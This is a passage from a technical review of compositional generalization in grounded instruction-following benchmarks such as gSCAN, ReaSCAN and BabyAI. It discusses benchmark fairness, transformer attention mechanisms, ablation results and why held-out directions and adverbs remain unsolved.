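Current multimodal models score around 90% on the older photograph benchmarks, where descriptions are short and many pictures have few objects of the same kind as the target. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, chose photographs with at least three objects of that kind, including one that fits only part of the description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, scores between 88.9% and 92.7% on three older benchmarks but only 58.3% on theirs.

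They also checked whether models need the whole description by deleting one descriptor at random. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.4 points on the new benchmark and by about 5 on the old ones. If every descriptor were essential and the model used them all, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit the description, and accuracy should fall much further. So either many descriptors are still redundant, or the model was not using them.

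In robotics, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, argue that many benchmark scenes allow only one sensible task, so a robot can succeed without the instruction. They measure this as the remaining uncertainty about the task T once one has seen the scene S:

H(T | S) = −∑ₛ p(s) ∑ₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

The value is zero if each scene has one task, and four bits if each has sixteen equally common tasks. Their benchmark averages 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks. A high value means the robot needs the instruction, but not necessarily every word of it. They therefore also chose the objects in their scenes about colour, size and shape so that no single attribute is always enough.

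Guo and colleagues score the choice of object and action separately from its execution. On these scenes, the robot policy π0.5 chose correctly 100% of the time when the test matched its training, 77.5% when the objects had swapped places, and 32.4% when the instruction recombined familiar attributes and actions. With an empty instruction it still scored 23.1% on the recombined tasks, so the instruction added only about nine points. The policy's failure was clearly more in choice than in motor control. But all the policies were fine-tuned on just 3,750 episodes covering 75 tasks, and more varied tasks might have produced a better result.

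### Why ReaSCAN's C2 split is unfair

Both original models did worst or nearly worst on C2, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the graph network cannot generalize to new recursive relations. Sikarwar and colleagues disagree because the training data don't contain the information a model would need to generalize this way.

In training, a two-clause command has the form "the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle". Both clauses describe the red square. C2 replaces "and" with "that is", which gives "the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder that is in the same column as a green circle". The second clause now describes the blue cylinder.

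A board could have two red squares, each in the same row as a blue cylinder. One square has a green circle below it, and the other has a green circle below the cylinder in its row. The command with "and" refers to the first square, and the C2 command refers to the second. An English speaker knows the difference, but these models start without any English. In their training data, "that is" and "and" both introduce a condition on the first object in the command, and nothing there shows that "that is" should attach to the nearest object.

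Sikarwar and colleagues tested whether their transformer treated "and" and "that is" as synonyms by replacing every "and" with "that is" in six other test sets. On average, 93.5% of its predictions stayed the same. Some of those sets may include commands without an "and", which the replacement would not change, so the B2 result is more informative. Every B2 command has two relations and therefore two clauses, and 95.3% of the predictions for B2 stayed the same.

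They also made the opposite change, replacing the second "that is" in the C2 commands with "and". The model's predictions for the original and changed commands agreed 93% of the time, and 99% of its predictions for the changed commands were correct. It had treated the second "that is" as "and", which its training allowed, and had followed that reading almost perfectly. The models' scores on C2 may stay above zero because the two readings sometimes agree. For example, if both relations are "in the same row as", all three objects are in one row on either reading.

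For a fairer test, Sikarwar and colleagues trained models on 100,000 of the original examples and 6,000 from C2, then tested them on 4,500 commands with one more level of nesting. Their best model scored 85.6%, so it could usually apply a nested "that is" at a depth it had not seen once the training data made the phrase's meaning clear. The researchers suspect that C1 has a similar flaw but have not found it.

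A later result supports their explanation. Kamali and colleagues used a large language model to translate each command into a logical program, and a trained network to find the objects that fit it. This system located the target in 95.9% of C2 examples, compared with 27.7% and 21.7% for two transformers trained only on ReaSCAN. The language model had already learned from other text how English relative clauses work. C2 is therefore an unfair test for a model that learns language only from ReaSCAN, but a reasonable one for a model trained on a lot of English text.

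### Which rival readings must training rule out?

The C2 dispute suggests that, in general, a test is fair only if training rules out the rival readings. Training can't rule out every rival, since any set of examples also fits a rule with an arbitrary exception for the held-out case. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness more precisely, using an imagined learner that knows in advance which steps a task consists of and in what order they combine, but not what each step does. The learner memorises the output of each step for every input it sees. Training data are fair if this learner ends up with a perfect score, which it will if each step receives every possible input at least once during training.

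This standard doesn't require training to include every whole combination. In one example, the task is to work out whether each of eight logical sentences, such as "if true, then not false", is true. Training on four of them is enough, because the "if … then" step receives only the values true and false, not the phrases that produced them.

The yellow-square test is fair for the same reason. For each object on the board, a learner can check whether the colour matches, then whether the shape matches, and then whether both answers are yes. The last step receives only a yes or no from each of the other two, and training on other colours and shapes covers all four pairs of answers. In C2, by contrast, a clause has to narrow down which blue cylinder is meant before the cylinder can help to identify the red square, and that step never occurs in training.

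By this standard A2 is also fair, because the same three checks find a red square. But the A2 training data also fit the rule "both match, and the object is not a red square", and constantly seeing red squares as distractors seems to push some models towards that rule. A learner with the right structure could pass a fair test, but not every failure on one comes from an inability to combine attributes.

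A fair test can also be undemanding. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) examined the method behind Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which has to work out a small artificial language from 14 examples. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, so the network mostly had to attach new words to familiar structures.

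When the structures varied, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word inputs to 64.5% on eight-word inputs, although training had included both lengths. The transformer scored 0% on rules that output one of their parts, a form absent from training. The decline with length is stronger evidence against the network because it happened within the range that training covered. The 0% score is more striking, but every rule in training produced a longer output, which could have led the network to produce longer outputs on the test too.

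## How do transformers solve the colour and shape splits?

The transformers that score above 99% on gSCAN's yellow and red squares compare every cell of the board with the words of the command before they choose any action. The gSCAN baseline lacks this step because only the LSTM that generates its actions attends to the words and cells. Several other methods also combine the command with information about the objects early, with more mixed results. In one very small transformer, researchers could trace the arithmetic that picks the object, which shows how a network can handle a colour and shape pairing it never trained on.

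### Cross-modal attention

Attention in a transformer lets each item in a list draw on other items. The network multiplies the vector for item i by a learned matrix to get a *query* qᵢ. Two other learned matrices turn the vector for item j into a *key* kⱼ and a *value* vⱼ. The dot product of query and key determines how much item i takes from item j:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

These weights add up to one, and item i receives the values mixed in those proportions.

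In *cross-modal* attention, the queries come from one kind of input and the keys and values from another. Qiu and colleagues' transformer has one stream of vectors for the words and another for the 36 cells. In each of six layers, the words and cells attend to each other. Given "walk to the yellow square", the vector for "yellow" can encode where the yellow objects are, and the vector for a cell can encode that its object fits two words of the command. A second stack of six layers then generates the actions, attending to both streams.

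Qiu and colleagues removed this exchange and retrained the network to see how much it matters. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over five runs.

| gSCAN split | Full transformer | Without cross-modal attention |
|---|---|---|
| A: random | 99.95 ± 0.02 | 96.69 ± 4.32 |
| B: yellow squares | 99.90 ± 0.06 | 31.42 ± 11.39 |
| C: red squares | 99.25 ± 0.91 | 32.39 ± 6.95 |
| E: "small" circles of size 2 | 99.02 ± 1.16 | 43.19 ± 22.82 |
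| F: pushing size-3 squares | 99.98 ± 0.01 | 96.50 ± 4.72 |

The reduced network still does well on the random split, since the part that generates the actions receives both the words and the cells and can combine them. It also passes split F, which requires only the object's size. Its score drops sharply on the three splits where it has to find an object from a description it never trained on. So a network can learn the task without cross-modal attention, but it doesn't generalize to new pairings.

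When the part of the network that writes the actions could attend only to the words, the network still scored 97.55% on yellow squares, so the word vectors must have picked up the target's location through the exchange. The network scored 95.65% when that part could attend only to the cells.

Qiu and colleagues think that attention from cells to words lets transformers solve these splits, because earlier models had attention only from words to cells. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it removed attention in both directions at once.

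### The specialised methods

Before this general-purpose transformer, researchers had designed several networks specifically for gSCAN. In *Think before you act*, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020) kept the LSTM baseline but added the auxiliary task of predicting the target's cell. They also used the prediction to weight the cells before the LSTM generated any actions. This raised the score on red squares from 23.51% to about 80%.

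When they kept the prediction but dropped the weighting, the network still predicted the target's location well, but its exact match was much lower. An agent can therefore represent where the target is and still fail to walk there. This may explain the original baseline's errors on red squares, which it made even though its attention was often on the right object. The method needs extra information in training, namely the correct cell for each example.

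Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, gave each word its own small recurrent network. A parser works out the structure of the command, which determines how the word networks are connected. Each network passes on only a map of weights over the board, so the networks for "square" and "yellow" can share only which locations to attend to. On yellow squares, the method scored 94.91% with a parser that produces logical formulas but 58.42% with one that links words by grammatical dependency.

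Even the better version scored only 67.72% on red squares, possibly because each word network still takes whole objects as input. The network for "red" could learn to respond to red circles and red cylinders but not to red squares, and nothing in training would correct it.

*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) introduced the graph network that Wu and colleagues tested on ReaSCAN. Over four rounds, each object receives a weighted mix of messages from the others, with weights that depend on the command. An object's final vector therefore reflects both its surroundings and the command. Without the messages, the score fell from 99.08% to 44.18% on yellow squares and from 80.31% to 35.95% on red squares.

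On "small" circles, this graph network averaged 87.32% over six runs, with a standard deviation of 27.38. Since no run can exceed 100%, these figures imply that five runs scored above the average and one scored around 30%. The network usually learned to treat size as relative.

Hein and Diepold (2022), in *A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN*, went furthest in separating the search for the object from walking to it. Their model's attention picks a single cell, and the rest of the network receives only that cell's position and contents, the command and the agent's own state. The model has about 50,000 trainable parameters, and the transformer has about three million. It scored at least 90% on splits A, C, E and F with 2% of the training data, while the transformer's scores on most splits dropped sharply with less than about 40% of the data. Like Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt's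 method, it learned with feedback about the target's location.

| Method | B: yellow squares | C: red squares | E: "small" circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | 54.96 | 23.51 | 35.02 |
| Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (version with the higher average) | 87.31 | 79.77 | 52.80 |
| Kuo and colleagues | 94.91 | 67.72 | 76.83 |
| Gao and colleagues | 99.08 | 80.31 | 87.32 |
| Hein and Diepold | 73.5 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
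| Qiu and colleagues | 99.90 | 99.25 | 99.02 |

The minimal model's low score on yellow squares is odd, because it had often walked to yellow squares in training and never to red ones. About half of its ten runs scored between 90% and 99%, and the others between 35% and 55%. It nearly always chose a square, but it chose the right colour only about 75% of the time.

Hein and Diepold also trained the model without using four kinds of object as targets: red squares, yellow squares, green cylinders and blue circles. It then scored 98.7% on a test of these four, so it can't have failed often on yellow squares. It apparently did better on yellow squares when they were never targets in training than when they were targets but no command called them yellow. Hein and Diepold suspect that the random starting weights make some runs more prone to failure on split B and that further training makes this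 worse. Their explanation fits the spread between runs, but it doesn't explain why withholding more from training would help.

### GroCoT on ReaSCAN and on spatial relations

Qiu and colleagues' transformer nearly solved gSCAN's object splits but scored only 58.9% on red squares in ReaSCAN, which has longer commands and better-chosen distractors. Sikarwar and colleagues made three changes to the model and called the result GroCoT.

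The first change in GroCoT is to treat each cell of the board as a separate input item and add its row and column numbers. The original transformer passed the board through small convolutional filters, which are poor at relating distant cells. This is a problem when a command includes "in the same row as" and the two objects are at opposite ends of the row.

The second change adds ordinary *self-attention* layers between the cross-modal ones, so that words can attend to other words and cells to other cells before the two streams exchange information. The third is the correction to ReaSCAN's input that gives boxes their own slots for colour and size.

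| ReaSCAN split | Original transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|
| A1: "yellow square" | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| A2: red squares | 58.9 | 93.1 |
| A3: "small cylinder" | 93.3 | 98.9 |
| B1: new pairs of objects | 79.8 | 93.9 |
| B2: new pair of relations | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| C1: a third clause | 75.9 | 76.3 |

Self-attention seems to have helped most with red squares. On its own, it raised the A2 score to 87.6%, compared with 75.2% for the new treatment of cells and 70.7% for the box slots. But self-attention combined with box slots scored only 79.6%. Each figure is an average of three runs with no reported spread, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

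The two separate streams were not essential. A version with the original transformer's standard self-attention scored 88.1% on A2 and averaged 80.8% over all seven held-out splits, compared with an average of 82.2% for GroCoT.

When Sikarwar and colleagues gave GroCoT the target's location, it scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split. The errors it makes without the location are therefore almost all failures to find the target.

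The gains are even larger on the spatial-relation splits of Qiu and colleagues.

| Split | Original transformer | The same, without cross-modal attention | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: random | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| II: red squares as target or reference | 64.4 | 46.7 | 98.6 |
| III: green squares with blue circles | 94.9 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| IV: yellow squares as target | 49.6 | 10.8 | 99.7 |
| V: target north of its reference | 59.3 | 86.3 | 99.5 |
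| VI: target south-west of its reference | 49.5 | 87.1 | 96.5 |

In the original transformer, cross-modal attention helped with new objects (II and IV) but hurt with new relations (V and VI). Qiu and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the training data too closely. GroCoT keeps cross-modal attention and does well on both kinds of split, so the trade-off was a fault of the original design. GroCoT also scores 96.5% on split VI, well above the roughly 86% that an agent could reach by understanding only "south". That score is therefore much better evidence than the baseline's that a network combined "south" and "west".

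### Choosing a model with held-out examples

Sikarwar and colleagues chose their best model with a validation set that included a few examples from every held-out split. They didn't train on these examples, and they searched only three learning rates and two batch sizes, but they still used information that a test of generalization is supposed to withhold. GroCoT's scores show that a transformer can learn to combine attributes from data that lack the combination, but not that someone with only the training data could have known which of several trained models had done so.

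This matters more if held-out scores vary widely between models that look equally good in training. In weaker versions of their model, Hein and Diepold saw accuracy on a held-out combination of a verb and an adverb jump up and drop again within a few batches of training. Accuracy on ordinary examples did not reliably reflect these swings. Anyone who picks a model by its held-out accuracy can therefore end up with one from a brief peak.

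On gSCAN, how the model is chosen makes little difference, because Qiu and colleagues chose theirs using ordinary examples and still scored above 99%. On ReaSCAN, Sikarwar and colleagues seem to have chosen the original transformer in the same way as GroCoT, so the 34-point gain on red squares probably comes from a fair comparison, although both scores may be too high. The comparison on the spatial-relation splits is less fair because the original transformer's scores there come from Qiu and colleagues, so part of GroCoT's gain could come from how its model was chosen.

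### A transformer small enough to follow

GroCoT has about 4.5 million parameters on ReaSCAN, too many to trace how it finds a red square. Sikarwar and colleagues therefore analysed the small transformer from RefEx, their simpler task of pointing to the target's cell. In the simplest version, a command consists of one of three colours and one of three shapes, such as "red cylinder".

Their network has one attention layer with a single *head*, so it computes only one set of attention weights. The two words and 36 cells form a list of 38 items. The input vector for a cell has a 1 in the slot for its object's colour, a 1 in the slot for its shape, and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are fixed, and the network learns only its attention matrices.

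The network adds what an item receives through attention to the item's own vector xᵢ. Writing W for a final learned matrix, the result is

rᵢ = xᵢ + W Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The score Lᵢ of a cell is the sum of all the numbers in rᵢ, and the network picks the cell with the highest score. The numbers in xᵢ add up to 2, one for colour and one for shape. If sⱼ stands for the sum of the numbers in W vⱼ, then

Lᵢ = 2 + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

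In the trained network, the terms in which j is another cell are close to zero. Only the two words are left:

Lᵢ ≈ 2 + αᵢ,red · s_red + αᵢ,cylinder · s_cylinder

Each term is large if the cell's object has the attribute the word names, and small otherwise, so the score works roughly as a count of matches.

For example, suppose that exp(q · k) is 6 when a word matches the cell's object and 1 in every other case, including between cells, and that s is 60 for both words and 0 for cells. These values are made up, but the network does the same calculation. A cell with a red cylinder matches both words, so its exponentials add up to 6 + 6 + 36 = 48, and each word gets 6/48 of the cell's attention. A red circle matches only "red", so the total is 6 + 1 + 36 = 43.

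| Object in the cell | Attention to "red" | Attention to "cylinder" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 6/48 = 0.125 | 6/48 = 0.125 | 2 + 60 × 0.250 = 17.0 |
| Red circle | 6/43 = 0.140 | 1/43 = 0.023 | 2 + 60 × 0.163 = 11.8 |
| Blue cylinder | 1/43 = 0.023 | 6/43 = 0.140 | 2 + 60 × 0.163 = 11.8 |
| Green square | 1/38 = 0.026 | 1/38 = 0.026 | 2 + 60 × 0.053 = 5.2 |

The network turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the board has only these four objects and an empty cell scores the same as the green square, the red cylinder gets a probability of about 99%.

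The second match adds a little less than the first, because the two words compete for the same attention. If a match counted for 6,000 instead of 6, a red circle would give nearly all its attention to "red", and a red cylinder would split nearly all its attention between the two words. Both would score almost 62, so the scores would barely distinguish them. Counting matches works only if each cell leaves part of its attention on the other cells, where it adds nothing to the score.

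Sikarwar and colleagues wrote out a cleaner set of matrices by hand, based on the pattern in the trained network, and these scored perfectly on every split. In some training runs, the network learned negative values of s for the words, with the attention pattern changed to match, but the method was the same.

### Why this works for unseen pairs, and how it can fail

The input vector for a red cylinder is the vector for red plus the vector for cylinder. The network multiplies this sum by a matrix, so the match between the object and the word "red" is also a sum:

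match(red cylinder, "red") = m(red, "red") + m(cylinder, "red")

The network learns one number, m, for each pairing of an attribute with a word. Six attributes and six words give 36 numbers, and none is specific to a combination such as red cylinder. If training contains no red cylinders, the network can still learn m(red, "red") from red circles and red squares, and m(cylinder, "cylinder") from blue and green cylinders. When a red cylinder first appears, every number in its score has already been trained. If the input instead had a separate slot for each of the nine kinds of object, the numbers for red cylinders would stay at their random starting values.

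This explains the perfect score on red circles, which were absent from training, but not why the same network did poorly on green squares until Sikarwar and colleagues removed most of the green-square distractors from training.

Even without a number for green squares, a network could learn to avoid them indirectly by lowering m(square, "green") and m(green, "square"). Suppose the command is "green circle" and the board has a green square. Lowering m(square, "green") makes the square match the command less well, which reduces the training error. This never increases the error on other training commands, because none of them refers to a green square. When a test command does, the green square matches both words less well than it should, and the network may choose a green circle instead.

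Sikarwar and colleagues don't trace the failure to particular numbers, so this account is a conjecture, but it fits both results. Red circles never appeared as distractors, so training put little pressure on the network to lower their scores, and fewer green squares on the boards would mean less pressure to lower theirs. The account also implies that a network can have the right structure for combining attributes and still fail on a held-out pair because of what it learned about the individual attributes.

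Size words work in a similar way. With commands like "small green circle", the one-layer network again scored 100% on all the held-out splits, including one where no training command called a green circle of size 2 small. In the trained network, larger objects match the word "big" more strongly than smaller ones. The network can therefore give each object a graded score and pick the highest, without comparing objects with each other during attention. The score differences between sizes have to be smaller than the penalty for a wrong colour or shape, so that a large red circle doesn't beat a smaller green one when the command is "big green circle".

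A transformer needs at least two layers to follow commands that relate two objects with phrases such as "the same colour as", presumably one layer for each object. On ReaSCAN, where a command can describe three objects, the accuracy of attention-only transformers stops improving after about three layers on most splits. This suggests that the transformers repeat the same kind of matching, but nobody has traced the calculation in a network of that size.

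### Where the scores stand now

gSCAN's object splits are solved, since GroCoT's scores of at least 99.8% leave hardly any room to improve.

The most recent ReaSCAN scores appear to be those of Kamali and colleagues. Their system, NeSyCoCo, combines a language model with a trained network and builds in what the RefEx network learned. For "the blue square", the language model writes the program "blue(x) and square(x)". The trained network gives every object a score between 0 and 1 for each word, and the program multiplies each object's scores. An object that scores 0.9 for both words gets 0.81, while one that scores 0.9 for one word and 0.1 for the other gets 0.09.

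Kamali and colleagues built on a system that used unbounded scores and took the lowest one, so a word with scores on a different scale could distort the result. They bounded the scores, multiplied them instead of taking the lowest, and adjusted the other logical operations to match, which raised accuracy on red squares from 80.3% to 91.7%. Representing each word by a vector learned from ordinary text raised it to 94.1%.

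Kamali and colleagues measure only whether a system finds the right object. They also list results for *Syntax-Guided Transformers*, an earlier method from two of the same researchers that uses the command's grammatical structure to restrict which words attend to each other.

| ReaSCAN split | GroCoT, exact match | Syntax-guided transformer, object found | NeSyCoCo, object found |
|---|---|---|---|
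| A1: "yellow square" | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| A2: red squares | 93.1 | 97.3 | 94.1 |
| A3: "small cylinder" | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| B1: new pairs of objects | 93.9 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| B2: new pair of relations | 86.0 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| C1: a third clause | 76.3 | 92.5 | 96.8 |

Kamali and colleagues' comparison lists GroCoT as finding only 85.7% of red squares. This matches a figure from Sikarwar and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to read the target's location from GroCoT's encoder, without the part that writes actions. The full model produced the entire correct sequence in 93.1% of cases, so it must have found the target at least about that often. NeSyCoCo's lead on red squares is therefore at most about one point, rather than the eight the comparison implies, and the syntax-guided transformer does better than both. NeSyCoCo's main advantage is on commands that relate several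 objects.

Red squares in ReaSCAN remain the hardest of the colour, shape and size splits, with error rates of roughly 3% to 7%. But on gSCAN's held-out direction split, both GroCoT and the transformer it is based on score 0%. Newer research on combining familiar parts has often used text-only tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN and three other such datasets, and Willkomm and colleagues also use SCAN.

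## Why is a held-out direction harder than a held-out colour and shape?

gSCAN's split D withholds a direction. In training, the target can lie anywhere except to the south-west of the agent, and at test time it always lies there. The commands and objects are ordinary, and the agent has had plenty of practice at walking south and at walking west. Yet the LSTM baseline of Ruis and colleagues scored 0% on the 88,642 test examples, and so did Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which scores above 99% on yellow and red squares.

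In the yellow-square test, the description is new and the walk is familiar. In split D, it is the other way round.

### The missing turn

The agent always starts facing east, and the correct sequence covers the horizontal distance first. Reaching a target due north therefore takes one left turn, due south one right turn, and due west two left turns. The table shows the diagonal routes, where "walk" means one or more steps.

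| | Then north | Then south |
|---|---|---|
| East first | walk, left, walk | walk, right, walk |
| West first | left, left, walk, right, walk | left, left, walk, left, walk (held out) |

Every part of the held-out route occurs in training, but when a training command has no adverb, an agent that has turned left twice and walked west never turns left again.

The turn in the middle of the route also depends on the combination of the two directions. It is left when going north-east, and right when going north-west or south-east. A network that adds the effect of going west to the effect of going south would predict a right turn even more strongly for the south-west, where the correct turn is left. Colours and shapes are easier in this respect, because a network can find a red cylinder by adding the match with "red" to the match with "cylinder".

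Route length does not explain why split D is harder. Spilsbury and colleagues report that correct sequences average 18.0 actions in split D and 16.5 in split F, where the transformer is almost perfect.

### Where the agents stop

The baseline usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn towards the target. It ended in the target's row or column 63.10% of the time. Qiu and colleagues give a breakdown for their transformer.

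| Where the agent ended | Share of split D |
|---|---|
| In the target's row only | 45.30% |
| In the target's column only | 32.91% |
| At the target | 0.00% |
| In neither | 21.78% |

In one of their examples, the target is one cell west and one cell south of the agent. The transformer turned right, walked one step south and stopped, as if the target were due south. A network that got only the middle turn wrong would have gone west and then north, so the missing left turn is at best part of the explanation.

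Sikarwar and colleagues object that an agent's final position does not reliably show whether it found its target, partly because pushing or pulling an object can move the agent away from where the object was. The pattern in split D does not depend on such commands, though. In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) looked only at plain walking commands and again found that the baseline usually ended in the right row or column but never at the target.

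### Telling the network where the target is

A more direct way to test whether the agent has trouble identifying the target is to tell it where the target is. Sikarwar and colleagues added the number of the target's cell to the end of each command and trained GroCoT, their improved transformer, on these commands.

| gSCAN split | Location not given | Location given |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, E and F: colour, shape and size | 99.8 to 99.9 | 99.9 to 100 |
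| D: targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| G: "cautiously" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| H: pulling while spinning | 22.9 | 23.4 |

GroCoT's score on D left plenty of room for improvement, but the hint did not change it. The model may not have used the number on D, but it can use one, since the same hint raised its score on ReaSCAN's red squares from 93.1% to 99.9%.

The modular network of Ruis and Lake provides similar evidence. It also scored 0% on D, even though it has a separate part for planning the route, which receives the positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's heading, as plain numbers.

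GroCoT scores 96.5% when the held-out direction, "south-west", only identifies the target, as in "a blue square south-west of a red circle". The same kind of network can therefore combine "south" and "west" to choose an object but not to build a route.

Spilsbury and colleagues distinguish *inductive* generalization, which means giving a familiar kind of output for a new combination of inputs, from *productive* generalization, which means putting familiar outputs together in a new way. Splits B, C, E and F require the inductive kind, and D, G and H require the productive kind.

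### Updating the board after each action

An ordinary gSCAN network sees only the starting board, so it has to keep track of where its actions have taken the agent. In Setzler and colleagues' recursive decoding, the network predicts one action, a program moves the agent, and the network receives the new board before predicting the next action. Once the agent has walked far enough west, its target is due south and the rest of the route resembles a short task from training.

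The resemblance is imperfect in the original data. The agent always starts facing east, so training contains no board on which it faces west and has to go south. Split D is therefore arguably unfair by the standard of Geiger and colleagues, which requires every step of a task to receive all its possible inputs in training. One such step is choosing a turn from the current heading and the required direction, and in training it never receives "facing west, go south".

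Setzler and colleagues also made a version of the data in which the agent starts with a random heading, and the training set still has no targets to the south-west. They used the LSTM baseline throughout.

| Exact match on split D | Agent starts facing east | Random starting heading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence from the first board | 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.11 |
| Board updated after each action | 3.11 ± 0.87 | 43.60 ± 6.05 |

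With random headings, the turns needed to go south-west are no longer new. An agent that starts facing west, for example, needs "left, left, walk, left, walk" to reach a target in the north-east. But the ordinary baseline still scored only 0.28%, so it could not connect the target's relative position, south-west, to a sequence of turns it had practised elsewhere. New actions therefore don't fully explain the failure on split D.

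Recursive decoding also trains the network on many more boards, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Setzler and colleagues trained the ordinary baseline on all the intermediate boards as well, and it scored 0.29% on D. The extra boards helped only when the network could also use updated boards at test time.

The 43.60% understates what the agent could do, because exact match accepts only one route. On plain walking commands, the agent reached the target 86.32% of the time, and more than a third of these successes did not follow the expected sequence. In some, the agent set off the wrong way and then corrected itself. The alternative routes were on average within five actions of the expected length, whereas random walks that stopped at the target were about 250 actions longer, so the agent was not reaching it by chance.

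The method does even better on gSCAN's length test, which uses a larger board and limits training to sequences of up to 15 actions. The baseline scored 19.32% on sequences of 16 actions, 1.71% on 17, and 2.10% overall, compared with 84.42% for recursive decoding. Setzler and colleagues suspected that the baseline had learned to count its steps, so they trained a small network to predict the step number from the model's internal state. The prediction was within one step of the correct number 99.54% of the time for the baseline and 22.43% for recursive decoding. A network that relies on such a count could easily fail once the count exceeds any in training.

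Recursive decoding takes more computation because the network has to process the board again for every action. It also requires a way to work out how each action changes the world. This is trivial in gSCAN, and an agent acting in a real environment gets the updated view anyway.

### Adverbs

Splits G and H also combine familiar objects with unfamiliar behaviour. In H, the agent has to pull an object "while spinning", which means making four left turns before each move. Training includes 66,229 examples of spinning and 68,700 of pulling, but none that combine the two. Qiu and colleagues' transformer ended in the right place 88.16% of the time but produced the exact action sequence only 22.16% of the time. In their example of a failure, the agent finds the right object but leaves out some of the required actions.

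Even 22% may overstate what these networks can do. Very different networks get almost the same score on H (22.70% for the LSTM baseline, 22.9% for GroCoT and 21.94% for recursive decoding). This may be because about a fifth of the objects have no room to move, so the agent only has to walk to them while spinning, which it has practised. If so, these networks almost never managed to combine spinning with pulling. Nobody seems to have checked this, but scoring only the examples that contain a "pull" action would be an easy test.

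Recursive decoding does not help here, which makes sense because four left turns leave the agent facing the same way as before. The updated board shows how far the agent still has to go, but it looks the same before and after the spin, so it doesn't show whether the agent has already spun.

Split G is better evidence about learning from few examples than about combining known parts. The agent has to act "cautiously", by turning left, right, right and left before each step, but it sees that word in only one training example among 367,933, so it has hardly had a chance to learn what the word means. The baseline scored 0%, and only 4.63% with 50 examples of the word. Qiu and colleagues' transformer also scored 0%, although it reached the right place 97.91% of the time.

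Training on more adverbs can help, but not with every network. Ruis and Lake added up to 150 invented adverbs, and their ordinary baseline still could not combine a known verb and adverb in a new way. Their modular network, which handles the adverb separately from the route, beat the best earlier scores by 70% on one adverb split and 40% on the other.

### Demonstrations and hand-written rules

Spilsbury and colleagues tried *in-context learning*, in which a network receives several solved examples along with each new task. One network generates commands similar to the test command, a second carries them out on the same board, and a third uses the results as demonstrations. During training, the researchers kept shuffling which symbol stands for which action so that the third network had to rely on the demonstrations.

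They compared these generated demonstrations with ideal ones from hand-written rules. The table gives exact match in percent.

| | D: south-west | G: "cautiously" | H: pulling while spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without demonstrations | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Generated demonstrations | 3 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal demonstrations | 50 | 0 | 86 |

For H, the demonstrations can show pulling and spinning separately, and the network combines them. For D, the network that produces the demonstrations was never trained to walk south-west either, and only 24% of its demonstrations were correct, compared with 56% for H.

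Ideal demonstrations remove that problem because they include correct routes to the object the agent has to reach, so the score of 50% is still surprisingly low. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute it to the sequences for D and G having patterns that are rare in training even after the shuffling. This explanation is convincing for G, whose pattern matches 0.0001% of the training data, but less so for D, whose pattern matches 6%, or about 22,000 examples.

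Split D is easy for a system that already has the rules of movement. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), GPT-3 translates the command into simple facts and a hand-written logic program plans the route. The better version of this system got all of the first 1,000 examples right in every split, including D, G and H. But its planner did not have to learn from data without south-west routes, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained on such data can produce those routes.

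Text-only tests show a similar divide. *ALTA* (2024) reports that no transformer had reliably solved the hardest SCAN splits, including the one with longer action sequences, without help from a symbolic system. These results concern networks that learn a task from its own training set. A current large language model's training text describes many routes that go south and then west, so this combination is not held out for that model.

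### What a score of zero can mean

An agent that scores 0% on a held-out combination may still know which object the command refers to. An experimenter can test this by giving the agent the target's location, or by keeping the command and objects the same and moving only the agent's starting point, so that the target lies in a familiar direction. If the agent succeeds after the move, it understood the description. gSCAN's random split is roughly this second test, and the transformer that fails on every south-west target scores 99.95% on it.

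Where an agent stops can also be misleading about why it failed. Suppose the target is a blue square to the south-west and a green circle lies due south, in the same row as the square. An agent that walks south and stops will end at the circle. It will seem to have mistaken the circle for its target, or to prefer circles, when it may only have been unable to complete the route.

Measuring target identification alone can hide navigation failures. A system that only has to point to the right cell, as in some of the ReaSCAN comparisons, cannot fail at navigation, so a perfect score is no evidence that an agent could reach the cell.

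## What happens when agents learn by acting in BabyAI and similar worlds?

A gSCAN agent learns by copying correct action sequences, and it usually has to choose all its actions after seeing only the starting board. In BabyAI, a gridworld that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent gets a new view after every action and can learn from reward alone. Some BabyAI agents handle held-out combinations almost perfectly, but their success can be harder to interpret than success in gSCAN, because an agent that sees the results of its actions may find the target by trying one object after another.

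### How BabyAI works

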